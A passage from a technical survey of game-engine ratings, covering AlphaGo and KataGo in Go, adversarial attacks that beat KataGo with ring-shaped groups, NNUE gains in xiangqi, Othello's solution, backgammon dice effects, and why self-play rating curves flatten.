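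The link to human players is even weaker. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias", but the match with Lee Sedol had only five games. AlphaGo Zero was clearly far stronger than any human or older program, but its rating of 5,185 could easily be off by hundreds of points.

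Most of the 3,300-point gap is between neural programs. AlphaGo Fan was already about 1,240 points ahead of Crazy Stone, and its successors added the other 2,000. To find out where the later gains came from, Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same set of games. Residual connections, which make deep networks easier to train by letting information skip layers, added more than 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

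After that, the gains shrank. In Silver and colleagues' preprint, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, a gap of 70 rating points.

### Open programs and KataGo

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, but others rebuilt it from the papers. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes the main open programs. Volunteers donated computing time to train Leela Zero. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics processors for two weeks, and it then beat professional players. AlphaGo Zero's strength therefore did not depend on anything unique to DeepMind, though training such a program required expensive hardware.

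KataGo greatly reduced the computation needed for training. Its creator, Wu, trained it for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, a total of 1.4 processor-years (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). ELF OpenGo had used about 74 processor-years on the same type of chip, roughly fifty times as much. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF with equal numbers of simulations, a lead of 69 ± 36 points. With equal time per move, it led by 81 and 96 points in two other matches. Wu also estimated that KataGo learned at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero.

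Several techniques contributed to the saving:

- AlphaZero learns only who won each game. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. When it loses because it misjudged one corner, the correction goes to that corner. Without these extra predictions, training took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.
- Learning to judge positions requires many finished games, while learning to choose moves requires deep searches. KataGo searches a quarter of its moves thoroughly and plays the rest quickly, which provides both. Using the same search for every move took 1.37 times as long.
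- Special layers in the network summarise the whole board, so that a move in one corner can depend on the situation in another. Removing them made training take 1.6 times as long.
- KataGo receives some hand-chosen features as inputs, such as which stones are close to capture. Training without these and two small Go-specific shortcuts took 1.55 times as long, and the network was 161 points weaker after two days.

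Together with two smaller improvements, these account for a factor of about nine. Wu thinks the short test runs understate the benefit, because several techniques helped more as training went on, and attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. The last item in the list shows that handcrafted features still save training time, even though a network can learn to play superbly without them.

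KataGo later became a volunteer project as well. By 2022 its training had used at least 43 processor-years, still less than ELF used in its two weeks of training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo, with 512 simulations per move, would rate about 4,500 on a public list of professionals, where the best human had 3,845. They started from ELF's 20 wins in 20 games against four leading professionals and assumed that ELF would beat the strongest human at least 90% of the time, although that record rules out only a true score below about 83%. They then compared ELF with KataGo indirectly, through other programs. One step was a gap of 823 points, which took 3,200 games to measure because the weaker side won only 27.

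KataGo is still the standard open-source Go program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues call it the strongest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats it as the closest practical model for self-play training on a small budget.

### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues also trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. When they looked ahead, they used KataGo's network to predict its replies. A program trained by ordinary self-play never faces such an opponent, because both sides share the same weaknesses.

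The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues blocked that trick, the next attacker exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, often until the previous move. With 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to beat any professional in normal play, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

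The same attacker loses to amateurs, so those games would place it below them. If it were rated only by its games with KataGo, it would be above 5,100, almost 1,300 points above the best human, because a score of 97.3% converts to a lead of 623 points.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a leading KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the program nine handicap stones. Other Go programs share the weakness. The attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either.

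Wu had described a related weakness in 2019 on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm. Go programs misjudged very large fights and unusual shapes, and failed almost completely on problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Wu trained KataGo for a week, starting about 70% of its games from positions in that problem. It learned to judge the fights well and found new moves that seemed to turn a three-point win for Black into a narrow win for White. The network could learn these positions, but normal self-play had produced too few of them.

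KataGo's developers tried the same remedy against the ring attack. From December 2022, they started a small fraction of KataGo's training games from ring-attack positions, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences, with these results.

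| Target | Defence | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 512 | 91%, with a different trick |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from the newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
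| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81%, with a new attacker |
| New program | A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder to mount, and some made them less reliable. The new attacker that won 81% of games against the modified KataGo at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. But no defence stopped every attack, and most of the successful attacks still used a ring of stones.

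The last row shows the result of testing one explanation for the weakness. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its judgement from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. This program had the same weakness, so they now suspect that self-play training itself is the cause.

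A rating gap predicts scores against opponents similar to those in the games behind the ratings, but not against an opponent trained to exploit the program. These attacks don't shrink KataGo's lead over people and older programs such as Crazy Stone and Zen in ordinary play. They do show that KataGo's rating doesn't prove it understands every kind of position better than a weaker player, since an amateur can see the danger of the ring and avoid it.

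### Why the older programs did not catch up

Draws partly explain why the gaps differ in size. In Go, White usually receives 7½ points for moving second, and the half point rules out ties. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) compares the best programs of that year with the best humans and finds leads of more than 1,500 rating points in Go and shogi but less than 700 in chess, where most games between strong engines end in draws. But draws are also rare in shogi, where the older engines did catch up, so the lack of draws alone doesn't explain why they never did in Go.

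A more likely reason is that Go had no strong alpha-beta engine to improve. By 2017 the best shogi and chess engines were already stronger than any human, and programmers could replace their evaluation with NNUE while keeping the fast search they had spent years developing. The best older Go programs were still at amateur level, and they used a search that AlphaGo had already combined with neural networks. Adding a good network to Crazy Stone would have produced a program much like AlphaGo.

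Search also contributes less in Go relative to the network. AlphaGo Zero's network without any search, playing the move it considered most likely, was rated 3,055, more than 1,100 points above Crazy Stone with its full search. A fast Go engine would have to fit most of this judgement into a much smaller network, and in AlphaGo's tests even small losses in the policy network's accuracy made the program play much worse. NNUE's shortcut would still apply, since most moves in Go add a single stone. Judging whether large groups will survive is probably harder, and the small later layers of such a network may not be able to do it.

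## Xiangqi, Othello and backgammon

Three other games show how much a rating gap depends on the older engine and on the game itself. In xiangqi, or Chinese chess, programmers have switched to NNUE from handcrafted evaluations that varied widely in quality. Othello engines with handcrafted patterns became so strong that one helped prove the result of perfect play. In backgammon, the weaker player often wins because of the dice.

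### Replacing the evaluation in xiangqi

Xiangqi has chess-like pieces on a board of 9 by 10 points. Because the kings are exposed, a strong attack can be worth several pawns, so an engine that mainly counts material will often misjudge a position.

Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, replaced the handcrafted evaluation in their own xiangqi engine with a small NNUE network. The new version won 65% of its games against the old one, a gain they estimate at around 100 rating points. If 65% was the average score, with draws counted as half a win, the Elo formula gives 108 points. If 65% counts only wins and another 10% of the games were drawn, the score was 70% and the gap 147 points. They do not report the number of games or the thinking time. The margin of error would be about 70 points for 100 games and about 23 for 1,000.

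The old evaluation was very weak. It used only piece-square tables, which give each kind of piece a fixed value on each square, whatever else is on the board. It ignored trapped pieces and pieces working together, and the engine regularly fell for an opening trap in which the opponent gives up four pawns for a mating attack. The engine's search was much more modern. *Complete Implementation of WXF Chinese Chess Rules* (2024), which seems to describe the same program, lists most of the standard techniques for searching unpromising moves less deeply. A programmer could probably have gained many of the 100 points by writing a better evaluation by hand.

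The network was also small, with about 207,000 weights compared with some 32 million in Nasu's shogi network. To train it, Tan and Watkinson Medina took positions from 44,000 games between masters and 30,000 games between engines, tried every legal move in each, and kept only quiet positions. They excluded positions with a check, those where playing out the captures changed the score by more than 0.6 of a pawn, and those where a search changed it by more than 0.7.

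The network's training scores came from the old piece-square tables, which makes the gain a little puzzling. The tables produce a plain sum, and a network that copied it perfectly would play no better. However, if the scores came from a search that used the tables, the network could learn some of what the search found, such as which arrangements soon lose material. Tan and Watkinson Medina do not specify which kind of score they used.

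The same switch gained far more in Fairy-Stockfish, Fichter's program for many chess variants. Fairy-Stockfish (2021) reports matches of 200 games between its NNUE and handcrafted versions in xiangqi and in janggi, the Korean relative of xiangqi. The table also includes two chess engines, Ratsu and Stockfish. Eetu Rantala announced the Ratsu result in the forum thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026*. The Stockfish figure includes gains from some other improvements.

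| Engine and game | Thinking time | Score of the NNUE version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Watkinson Medina's engine, xiangqi | Not stated | 65% | About 100 |
| Fairy-Stockfish, xiangqi | 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | 95.75% | 541 ± 95 |
| Fairy-Stockfish, xiangqi | 30 seconds + 0.3 per move | 95.75% | 541 ± 108 |
| Fairy-Stockfish, janggi | 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | 88.25% | 350 ± 73 |
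| Fairy-Stockfish, janggi | 30 seconds + 0.3 per move | 84.75% | 298 ± 67 |
| Ratsu, chess | Not stated | Not stated | 331 |
| Stockfish 12, chess | Various | About 68% | About 130 |

Fairy-Stockfish gained five times as much in xiangqi as Tan and Watkinson Medina's engine, probably because it had a better network rather than a weaker baseline. According to Fairy-Stockfish's *Playing strength*, its handcrafted version was about 100 points stronger than ElephantEye and Cyclone, two specialised xiangqi engines, though that estimate comes from fewer than 100 games. ElephantEye's evaluation accounts for mobility and trapped pieces, so Fairy-Stockfish probably started with a stronger handcrafted evaluation than Tan and Watkinson Medina's engine did. The rating gap depends on the quality of both evaluations, so a test with a poor network can understate how much a good one would gain.

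In Fairy-Stockfish, NNUE also runs faster than the handcrafted evaluation it replaced, because it avoids most of the general-purpose code that slows the handcrafted version. In Stockfish, NNUE halved the search speed. Stockfish's developers had also spent years improving its handcrafted features for chess alone. Both differences help to explain why the gain was 130 points in chess and several hundred in xiangqi and janggi. In shogi, Fairy-Stockfish's developers put the gain at more than 1,000 points, from an estimated 2700 to about 3800 on a shogi rating list.

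The leading xiangqi engines are a few hundred points stronger than Fairy-Stockfish with NNUE. Pikafish, a version of Stockfish specialised for xiangqi, also uses NNUE, and its developers reported in October 2022 that it was level with AlphaCat, a commercial engine. Adding up the gaps puts the top engines very roughly 900 points above ElephantEye, but this figure combines separate tests, one of them very small, run under different conditions.

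Pikafish's later progress was measured entirely between neural versions. The release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pikafish* list four successive gains between mid-October 2022 and early March 2023, totaling 132 points in fast games. That is more than Tan and Watkinson Medina gained by switching to a neural evaluation.

When Pikafish's developers tested their March 2024 version against the previous one, about half the games were drawn, even though the openings favoured one side. Xiangqi's rules should make draws less common than in chess, because a player who keeps giving check to avoid defeat loses the game. The network's 541-point gain in Fairy-Stockfish came from matches with at most 15 draws in 200 games. An equally large improvement in judgement would probably produce a smaller gap between two engines near Pikafish's level, because they would draw more often.

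### Othello's pattern tables against neural networks

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins. The disc count halfway through a game is of little use to an engine, because many of the discs will change colour again.

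Othello engines therefore evaluate patterns, such as an edge, a diagonal or the squares around a corner. People choose the squares in each pattern, and a table holds a weight for every arrangement of discs and empty squares. A pattern of ten squares, each empty, black or white, needs 3^10 = 59,049 weights, and engines usually keep separate tables for different stages of the game. Yamana and Hoshino (2026), in *Compressing the Evaluation Function With Small-Scale Deep Learning on Othello*, put the usual total at 10 to 40 million weights. As with the three-piece tables in shogi, a computer fits the weights, and the engine adds up those that match the position.

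Michael Buro's Logistello used such patterns, with weights fitted by regression, and beat the world champion Takeshi Murakami in 1997. Edax is a leading open-source engine of the same type. These engines rely on fast alpha-beta search and usually play the last 20 to 30 of a game's roughly 60 moves perfectly, because they can search to the end of the game. A better evaluation can therefore help only in the earlier moves.

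Early neural programs struggled against engines that searched only a few moves ahead. In *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec trained a network to predict human experts' moves and had it play without search. It scored about 60% over 2,000 games against Edax searching two moves ahead, a gap of about 70 rating points. When Edax searched five moves ahead, it was the stronger player, although the network still predicted human moves better.

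Another approach keeps the tables and lets a program choose the patterns. *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) describes agents whose patterns come from random walks across the board. Edax, playing at level 7 of 60, could still force one of these agents into moves that gave away the corners.

Norelli and Panconesi (2021) used the AlphaGo Zero method to train OLIVAW on free cloud computers. Training took 30 days and about 50,000 games of self-play. To get more from each game, OLIVAW also learned from positions that its search had examined closely but that never occurred on the board, using the search's estimate in place of a final result.

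OLIVAW's strongest version examined 10,000 positions per move and lost to Edax 4½ to 5½ over ten games. Edax searched ten moves deep and examined about two million positions per move. The score gives Edax a lead of 35 Elo points, but with so few games the margin of error is more than 200. In the full tournament of eight programs, OLIVAW finished two points ahead of Edax because it did better against the weaker programs.

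Edax also played the match well below full strength. It had no opening book and a fixed search depth, and Norelli and Panconesi matched the programs by the number of positions examined instead of by time. At the speed of its self-play games, OLIVAW would have needed about 12 seconds to examine 10,000 positions. Edax can search two million in well under a second on one processor core, so it would have searched much deeper with equal time.

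Small networks seem to suit Othello better, as they did shogi and chess. In Japanese work on the same compression method, Yamana and Hoshino replaced the large tables with networks that took 0.2% to 10% of the space and played equally well. A network that took 39.1% of the space played better than the full tables. They also used the method to build a program that could beat Edax 4.4. This is evidence that a network can improve on handcrafted patterns in Othello, but not that the gain is close to the 541 points in xiangqi.

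### The solution of Othello and the room above an engine

In 2023 the result of perfect play in Othello became known. Hiroki Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that the game is a draw. (He is neither the author of Elmo nor the historian of the shogi championship.) To prove a draw, he had to show that each player can avoid losing. That requires only one good move in each of the defender's positions, but an answer to every legal move by the opponent. He worked in four steps:

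1. He listed all 2,958,551 different positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images once, and had Edax estimate the result of each.
2. He picked 2,587 of these positions. If Edax's predictions for all of them were right, the starting position had to be a draw.
3. For each one, he found the positions 14 moves later that mattered to the proof, and a modified Edax searched them to the end of the game.
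4. Where a result differed from the estimate, he added it to the data and found out which further positions he had to solve. He stopped when none were left.

All 2,587 predictions were correct. The proof required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched 1.5 × 10^18 positions to do this. At Takizawa's measured speed, one 3-gigahertz core would have needed about 1,300 years. Alpha-beta search skipped almost all of Othello's roughly 10^28 possible positions.

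Takizawa changed Edax because it was designed for games that allow only seconds per move. Edax normally saves time in its early, shallow searches by stopping once a move looks good enough. He made it keep looking for the best move, so that the deeper searches could try that move first. Even so, Edax took a long time to solve some positions that one side was expected to win easily. Takizawa suggests that its evaluation may have large errors in such positions, especially those that rarely occur in real games. If so, the errors would seldom affect a match.

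Because Othello has been proved a draw from the normal starting position, no engine, however good its evaluation, can beat an opponent that makes no losing mistakes. An engine that draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest is only 35 rating points behind. The gap is 3 points if it draws 99% and 301 points if it draws 30%. How far a future engine could surpass Edax therefore depends on how often Edax turns a drawn position into a lost one.

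Results between strong Othello engines suggest that the room for one to outplay another is shrinking. Yamana's engine Egaroucid has played Edax 4.4 at five search levels, starting from many nearly even positions. The results show how the gap between the two engines changes as both search deeper, but they don't isolate the effect of Egaroucid's evaluation.

| Search level | Games | Draws | Egaroucid's lead in points | 95% interval |
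|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 3% | 93 | 78 to 109 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 4% | 144 | 128 to 160 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 12% | 51 | 36 to 65 |
| 15 | 500 | 20% | 55 | 28 to 82 |
| 21 | 200 | 30% | 31 | −9 to 73 |

The lead at level 21 is less than a quarter of the lead at level 5, and it may be due to chance. Deeper search probably corrects many of the mistakes that make one evaluation weaker than the other. More games then end in draws, as in chess. But 70% of the games at level 21 had a winner, so these engines were probably not playing perfectly, though some of the starting positions may already have been lost for one side.

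Perfect play does not guarantee the highest rating. Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, but after an opponent's mistake it may settle for a draw when it could win. An ordinary engine that sets more problems and punishes more mistakes could score better against weak opponents, and could therefore rank higher in a rating list dominated by them.

### TD-Gammon and the effect of dice

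Backgammon players race their pieces around a board according to the roll of two dice. In 1979 Hans Berliner's handcrafted program BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in a short match, though Berliner concluded that Villa had played better and the program had luckier dice.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed TD-Gammon, a backgammon program whose neural network learned from self-play, in the early 1990s. After each move, training adjusted the network's estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. Plaat lists TD-Gammon, along with Deep Blue and AlphaGo, among the advances that came more from experiment and engineering than from theory.

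TD-Gammon's main competitor was Tesauro's own Neurogammon, which won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Neurogammon had learned from expert moves and used handcrafted features. An early version of TD-Gammon whose only input was the raw board was about as strong. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features, and the resulting TD-Gammon 1.0 was clearly stronger than any earlier program. The improvement came from combining self-play with handcrafted features. Both programs were neural networks, so comparing them does not measure the gap between neural and handcrafted evaluation.

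Tesauro measured TD-Gammon's strength in points per game. An ordinary win counts one point, a gammon (a win before the loser has removed any pieces) two, and a still heavier win three. Players can also double the stakes during a game. Against leading human players, version 1.0 lost 13 points in 51 games, version 2.0 lost 7 in 38, and version 2.1 lost 1 in 40. The average loss fell from 0.25 points per game to 0.03.

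These series were too short to establish the improvement. If a quarter of games end in a gammon and nobody doubles the stakes, the result of one game has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the average over 51 games has an error margin of 0.36 points. Doubling makes that margin larger. TD-Gammon 1.0 could therefore have been as good as its opponents, and version 2.1 could have been well behind them.

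Points per game do not convert directly into Elo. A player who wins 48% of games, with 40% of those wins by gammon, gains 0.07 points per game on an opponent who wins 15% of their victories by gammon. The same player is 14 Elo points behind, because Elo counts only who won. A program trained to maximise points will take more risks for a gammon than a program trained only to win the game.

The dice also reduce the Elo gap itself. Suppose they decide 70% of games regardless of how the players move, half in favour of each side. Even a perfect player who won all the other games would score only 65%, a gap of 108 points. The limit would be the same if 70% of games were drawn, because a draw and a coin toss are both worth half a point on average.

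Measuring the gap takes longer with dice, because a game settled by the dice scores one point or zero, while a draw always scores half a point. In this example, the extra variation means a tester would need over four times as many games for the same margin of error.

The same difference in skill produces a larger rating gap in longer matches. A player who wins 55% of single games leads by 35 rating points. If the players count only who wins the majority of 101 games, that player wins about 84% of the time, which converts to a lead of almost 290 points.

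A similar calculation shows how much of the gap in xiangqi depends on the game itself. Fairy-Stockfish's network scored 95.75% against the handcrafted version, a lead of 541 rating points. If half of those games had been drawn or decided by dice, and the network had kept the same score in the rest, it would have scored 73% and led by 172 points. Its lead would have been smaller still against a better handcrafted evaluation, or one closer to perfect play.

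## What it means when a self-play rating curve goes flat

A program that learns from self-play usually improves quickly at first, then more and more slowly until its measured rating stops rising. This plateau may mean that the program is close to perfect play, that the network has learned all it can at its size and with its training settings, or that the ratings no longer reflect its progress.

### AlphaZero, MuZero and AobaZero in shogi

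AlphaZero overtook Elmo after 110,000 of its 700,000 training steps and ended at most 200 rating points higher, so the last five sixths of the run produced only a small part of the total gain. Silver and colleagues chose the length of the run based on resources. They note that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero eventually trained for about 100 times as long as AlphaZero needed to pass AlphaGo Lee in Go, an effort they did not repeat.

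DeepMind's MuZero levelled off at about the same rating as its predecessor, AlphaZero, in shogi, although it had to learn how moves change the board. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move. MuZero's network turns the current position into a list of numbers, predicts how a move would change that list, and estimates the result and the best moves from the new list. MuZero is given the legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the tree, its search can include illegal moves or continue past checkmate, but the network soon learns to assign a very low probability to moves that never occur.

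Schrittwieser and colleagues write only that MuZero "matched" AlphaZero. *The Stockfish of shogi* quotes ratings of 4666 for AlphaZero and a peak of 4646 for MuZero. AlphaZero's 20-point lead predicts a score of 52.9%, and if no games were drawn, it would take almost 1,200 games to distinguish that lead from equal strength. MuZero's peak is also the highest of many noisy measurements, so its usual level was probably a little lower.

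AlphaZero and MuZero may have levelled off at the same rating in shogi because of their shared design rather than a limit in the game itself. MuZero reused AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move, its exploration noise and most of its network design, and any of these could have limited both programs.

AobaZero, the open copy of AlphaZero's method, trains on much cheaper hardware. According to its entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, a graphics card costing 150,000 yen can generate about 10,000 self-play games a day. At that rate, one card would need six and a half years to play AlphaZero's 24 million shogi games. AobaZero's rating on the University of Tokyo's Floodgate server barely moved between late June and late July 2026, but its network advanced by only ten versions in that time. If the program were still gaining 100 points every thousand versions, ten versions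 would add only one point, so a flat month doesn't show that it has stopped improving.

### Possible causes and how to test for them

| Possible cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The network is too small | A larger network trained on the same games becomes stronger, while further training of the small one adds nothing |
| The learning rate is too high | The rating jumps soon after the programmer lowers it |
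| The self-play games lack variety | Games repeat the same lines, and starting some from unusual positions brings new gains |
| The training games use too little search | The rating rises again once they use more simulations per move |
| The program has a fault | A corrected version passes the old level with the same resources |
| The rating scale no longer separates the versions | New versions do better than old ones against other opponents or from other starting positions |
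| Play is close to perfect | More thinking time adds nothing, and a solver finds hardly any losing mistakes |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. Large steps make fast progress early on but later keep overshooting the best values. Smaller steps then let the weights settle. In KataGo's published training history, the rating jumps at the end of each run because Wu lowered the learning rate there. Judging a run by its ratings just before the jump would have underestimated what the network had already learned.

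Too little search can stop progress because the network learns by imitating its own search. Once its first guess is as good as the move that 800 simulations would find, imitating that search improves it little. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in the video game Ms. Pac-Man by training networks with different numbers of simulations per move, then having them all play with 50. The networks trained with more simulations improved faster.

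Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero in Go with searches of different lengths at each stage of training. Longer searches gave a large improvement throughout, so the search was still finding better moves than the network alone. If a Go curve flattens while this difference persists, the network probably can't learn what the search finds, which suggests a problem with its size or learning rate.

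A lack of variety in the training games is harder to notice, because the program never reaches the positions it plays badly. KataGo's weaknesses in huge fights and ring-shaped groups hardly affected its games against ordinary opponents. Those weaknesses shrank only after its developers added such positions to the training.

Bugs in the program can also be mistaken for limits of the method. KataGo's first run lasted a week. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that a second run, with major bugs fixed and slightly less hardware, passed the first run's strength in just over three days.

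### Why ratings among versions of one program overstate progress

Many training curves are based mainly on games between versions of the same program. A new version has learned from games against versions similar to the old one, so it has had a lot of practice exploiting the old one's mistakes. That practice helps less against other opponents, which make different mistakes. Weaknesses that all versions share don't lower a version's rating in these games.

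A self-play rating curve can rise without any improvement in play if networks are promoted on the results of short matches. AlphaGo Zero used a new network for its self-play games only if it scored at least 55% against the previous best, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. An equally strong network would reach 55% about 18% of the time in a match of 100 games and about 3% of the time in a match of 400. If the programmer added 35 points for every promotion, these chance results would keep raising the curve. AlphaZero dropped the test and trained a single network continuously.

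AlwaysHasIt's *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)* compares the self-play ratings of the chess engine Leela with estimates of the rating each network would have on CCRL's list. The estimates are based on at least 150 games per network against alpha-beta engines of similar strength.

Network 41400 had a self-play rating of 3024 and an estimated rating of 3433 against other engines. For network 42700, from later in the same run, the ratings were 3275 and 3492. The later network gained 251 points in self-play but only 59 against other engines, about a quarter as much. A 251-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 81%, and a 59-point lead to 58%.

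AlwaysHasIt estimates the error between networks at about 20 points. That looks too low for 150 games, because even if 60% were draws, each rating would have a margin of error of about 35 points. Averaging the ratings of neighbouring networks reduces the noise and shows when progress stopped.

| Networks | Average self-play rating | Average outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 41350 to 41500 (5 networks) | 3040 | 3430 |
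| 41950 to 42075 (7 networks) | 3159 | 3466 |
| 42500 to 42700 (4 networks) | 3252 | 3475 |

Between the first two groups, Leela gained 119 rating points in self-play and 36 against other engines. Between the last two, it gained 93 in self-play and 9 against other engines, which is well within the margin of error. By then Leela had nearly reached a plateau against other engines, while its self-play rating was still rising almost as fast as before.

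Lowering the learning rate did not end this plateau. Leela's developers lowered it around network 42420. The five listed networks before that point average 3464 on the outside scale, and the five after it average 3471. A volunteer continued training from network 42000 with a lower rate, and the resulting network was rated 3485, compared with 3487 for the original.

Self-play ratings can be far more inflated than this. A Go forum participant mentions 16,000 points for Leela's Go counterpart and attributes it partly to programs being more predictable than people. A predictable program repeats its mistakes, so a slightly better version can beat it nearly every time.

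### Scaling experiments on small games

In small games a solver can play perfectly, so researchers can check whether a rating plateau is at the level of perfect play. Jones (2021) did this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has no draws and gets harder as the board grows. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and set the rating of perfect play to zero.

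Each run's rating started at the level of random play, rose steeply and then levelled off. The best networks levelled off at a rating of about zero, and in 128 games each they did as well as MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards. Runs that levelled off well below zero were limited by the network or the length of training, because better play was still possible. Reaching perfect play took about seven times as much computation for each step up in board size. On the 9×9 board it took just under three hours on one graphics card.

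For the best networks at each level of computation, the rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase, until it reached the ceiling. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar straight lines in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. If players i and j have resources X, such as network size or training computation, the expected score of i is

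1 / (1 + (Xⱼ / Xᵢ)^α)

The exponent α says how much extra resources help. Multiplying them by ten adds 400·α rating points.

| Game | Resource | Exponent α | Points for ten times as much | Score against an opponent with half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training computation | About 1.3 | About 500 | About 70% |
| Connect Four | Training computation | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | Training computation | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
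| Connect Four | Network size | 0.88 | 352 | 65% |
| Pentago | Network size | 0.87 | 348 | 65% |

Jones rounds the score in Hex to two thirds and compares it with a lottery in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation, and the highest number wins. In this lottery, which corresponds to α = 1, a player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. Hex is steeper than the lottery and the other two games are much flatter, so the comparison doesn't hold for board games in general. Neumann and Gros suggest that the difference may come from the game, or from Jones making networks deeper as well as wider while they changed only the width.

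Researchers rated 1,326 Connect Four networks of many sizes, adding some randomness to the moves to prevent repeated games. To check for self-play inflation, they also rated their networks using only games against opponents of many strengths, which they made by adding different amounts of randomness to a perfect solver. The exponent relating playing strength to network size stayed almost the same. Inflation is therefore avoidable, at least in a small game with a varied pool of players.

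The Connect Four curve flattened only when the networks came within ten points of the solver, so the plateau reflects a limit of the game. For Pentago, Neumann and Gros used a less exact benchmark. They gave their best network ten times as much search and, for the first 17 turns of the game (counting both players' turns), restricted it to moves that a solver had found to be perfect. The largest networks came close to this player, so they were probably near the ceiling too.

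The two exponents also show how to divide a training budget. The best network size grows with computation C as

N ∝ C^0.62

With 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 17 times larger. For a fixed amount of computation, the best network is still improving when that computation is used up. A long plateau usually means that a larger network would have done better with the same amount of computation.

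Neumann and Gros point out that the curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero end in long, nearly flat stretches. If the same law applied, networks up to 100 times larger would have reached higher ratings in the same training time. But this estimate is extrapolated from tiny networks of a simpler design that played much smaller games, so an undersized network is a plausible but unproven cause of AlphaZero's shogi plateau.

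A program can also make up for less training with more search. In Hex, Jones found that ten times as much training computation could replace about 15 times as much search during play, down to a search of a single position. Since a tenfold increase in training added 500 points, each doubling of search is worth almost 130 points. In AlphaZero's shogi tests, a doubling was worth about half that. A network whose rating has stopped rising in training can therefore still become much stronger with more search time.

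### When larger networks stop helping

A larger network can make an engine stronger, but each evaluation takes longer, which is a disadvantage in a timed game. Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four networks the same amount of computation per move, so the larger ones searched fewer positions. Strength rose with network size up to a point and then stopped rising. With more computation per move, networks could be larger before strength stopped rising.

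*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in checkers and Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, playing strength increased with network size up to a point and then declined, even though all the networks used the same number of simulations. The networks had not reached perfect play. Another set of Oware networks, trained with different settings, reached higher ratings.

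Neumann and Gros trace the decline to how often the training games reach each position. In Connect Four and Pentago, the nth most common position occurs about 1/n times as often as the most common one. The common positions mostly come from the opening, which every game passes through. Networks learn these positions best, even though they are the hardest to solve by search.

In checkers and Oware, players capture pieces until few are left, so many different games end in the same nearly empty positions. The search can easily solve these endings without help, but they become very common in the training data. The larger Oware networks predicted the results of endings better than the smaller ones but predicted openings worse. The largest network's error on openings fell, leveled off and then rose late in training, but its average error over all positions kept improving, which hid the problem.

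Forgetting may explain this. The value of an opening changes as the players improve, so the network has to keep revising its estimate. It may lose that estimate while fitting endings, whose values hardly change during training because the result is already decided. But removing all late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, so this explanation is at best incomplete. It is also less likely to apply to shogi, where captured pieces return to play and the board doesn't empty.

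### How many rating classes fit below perfect play

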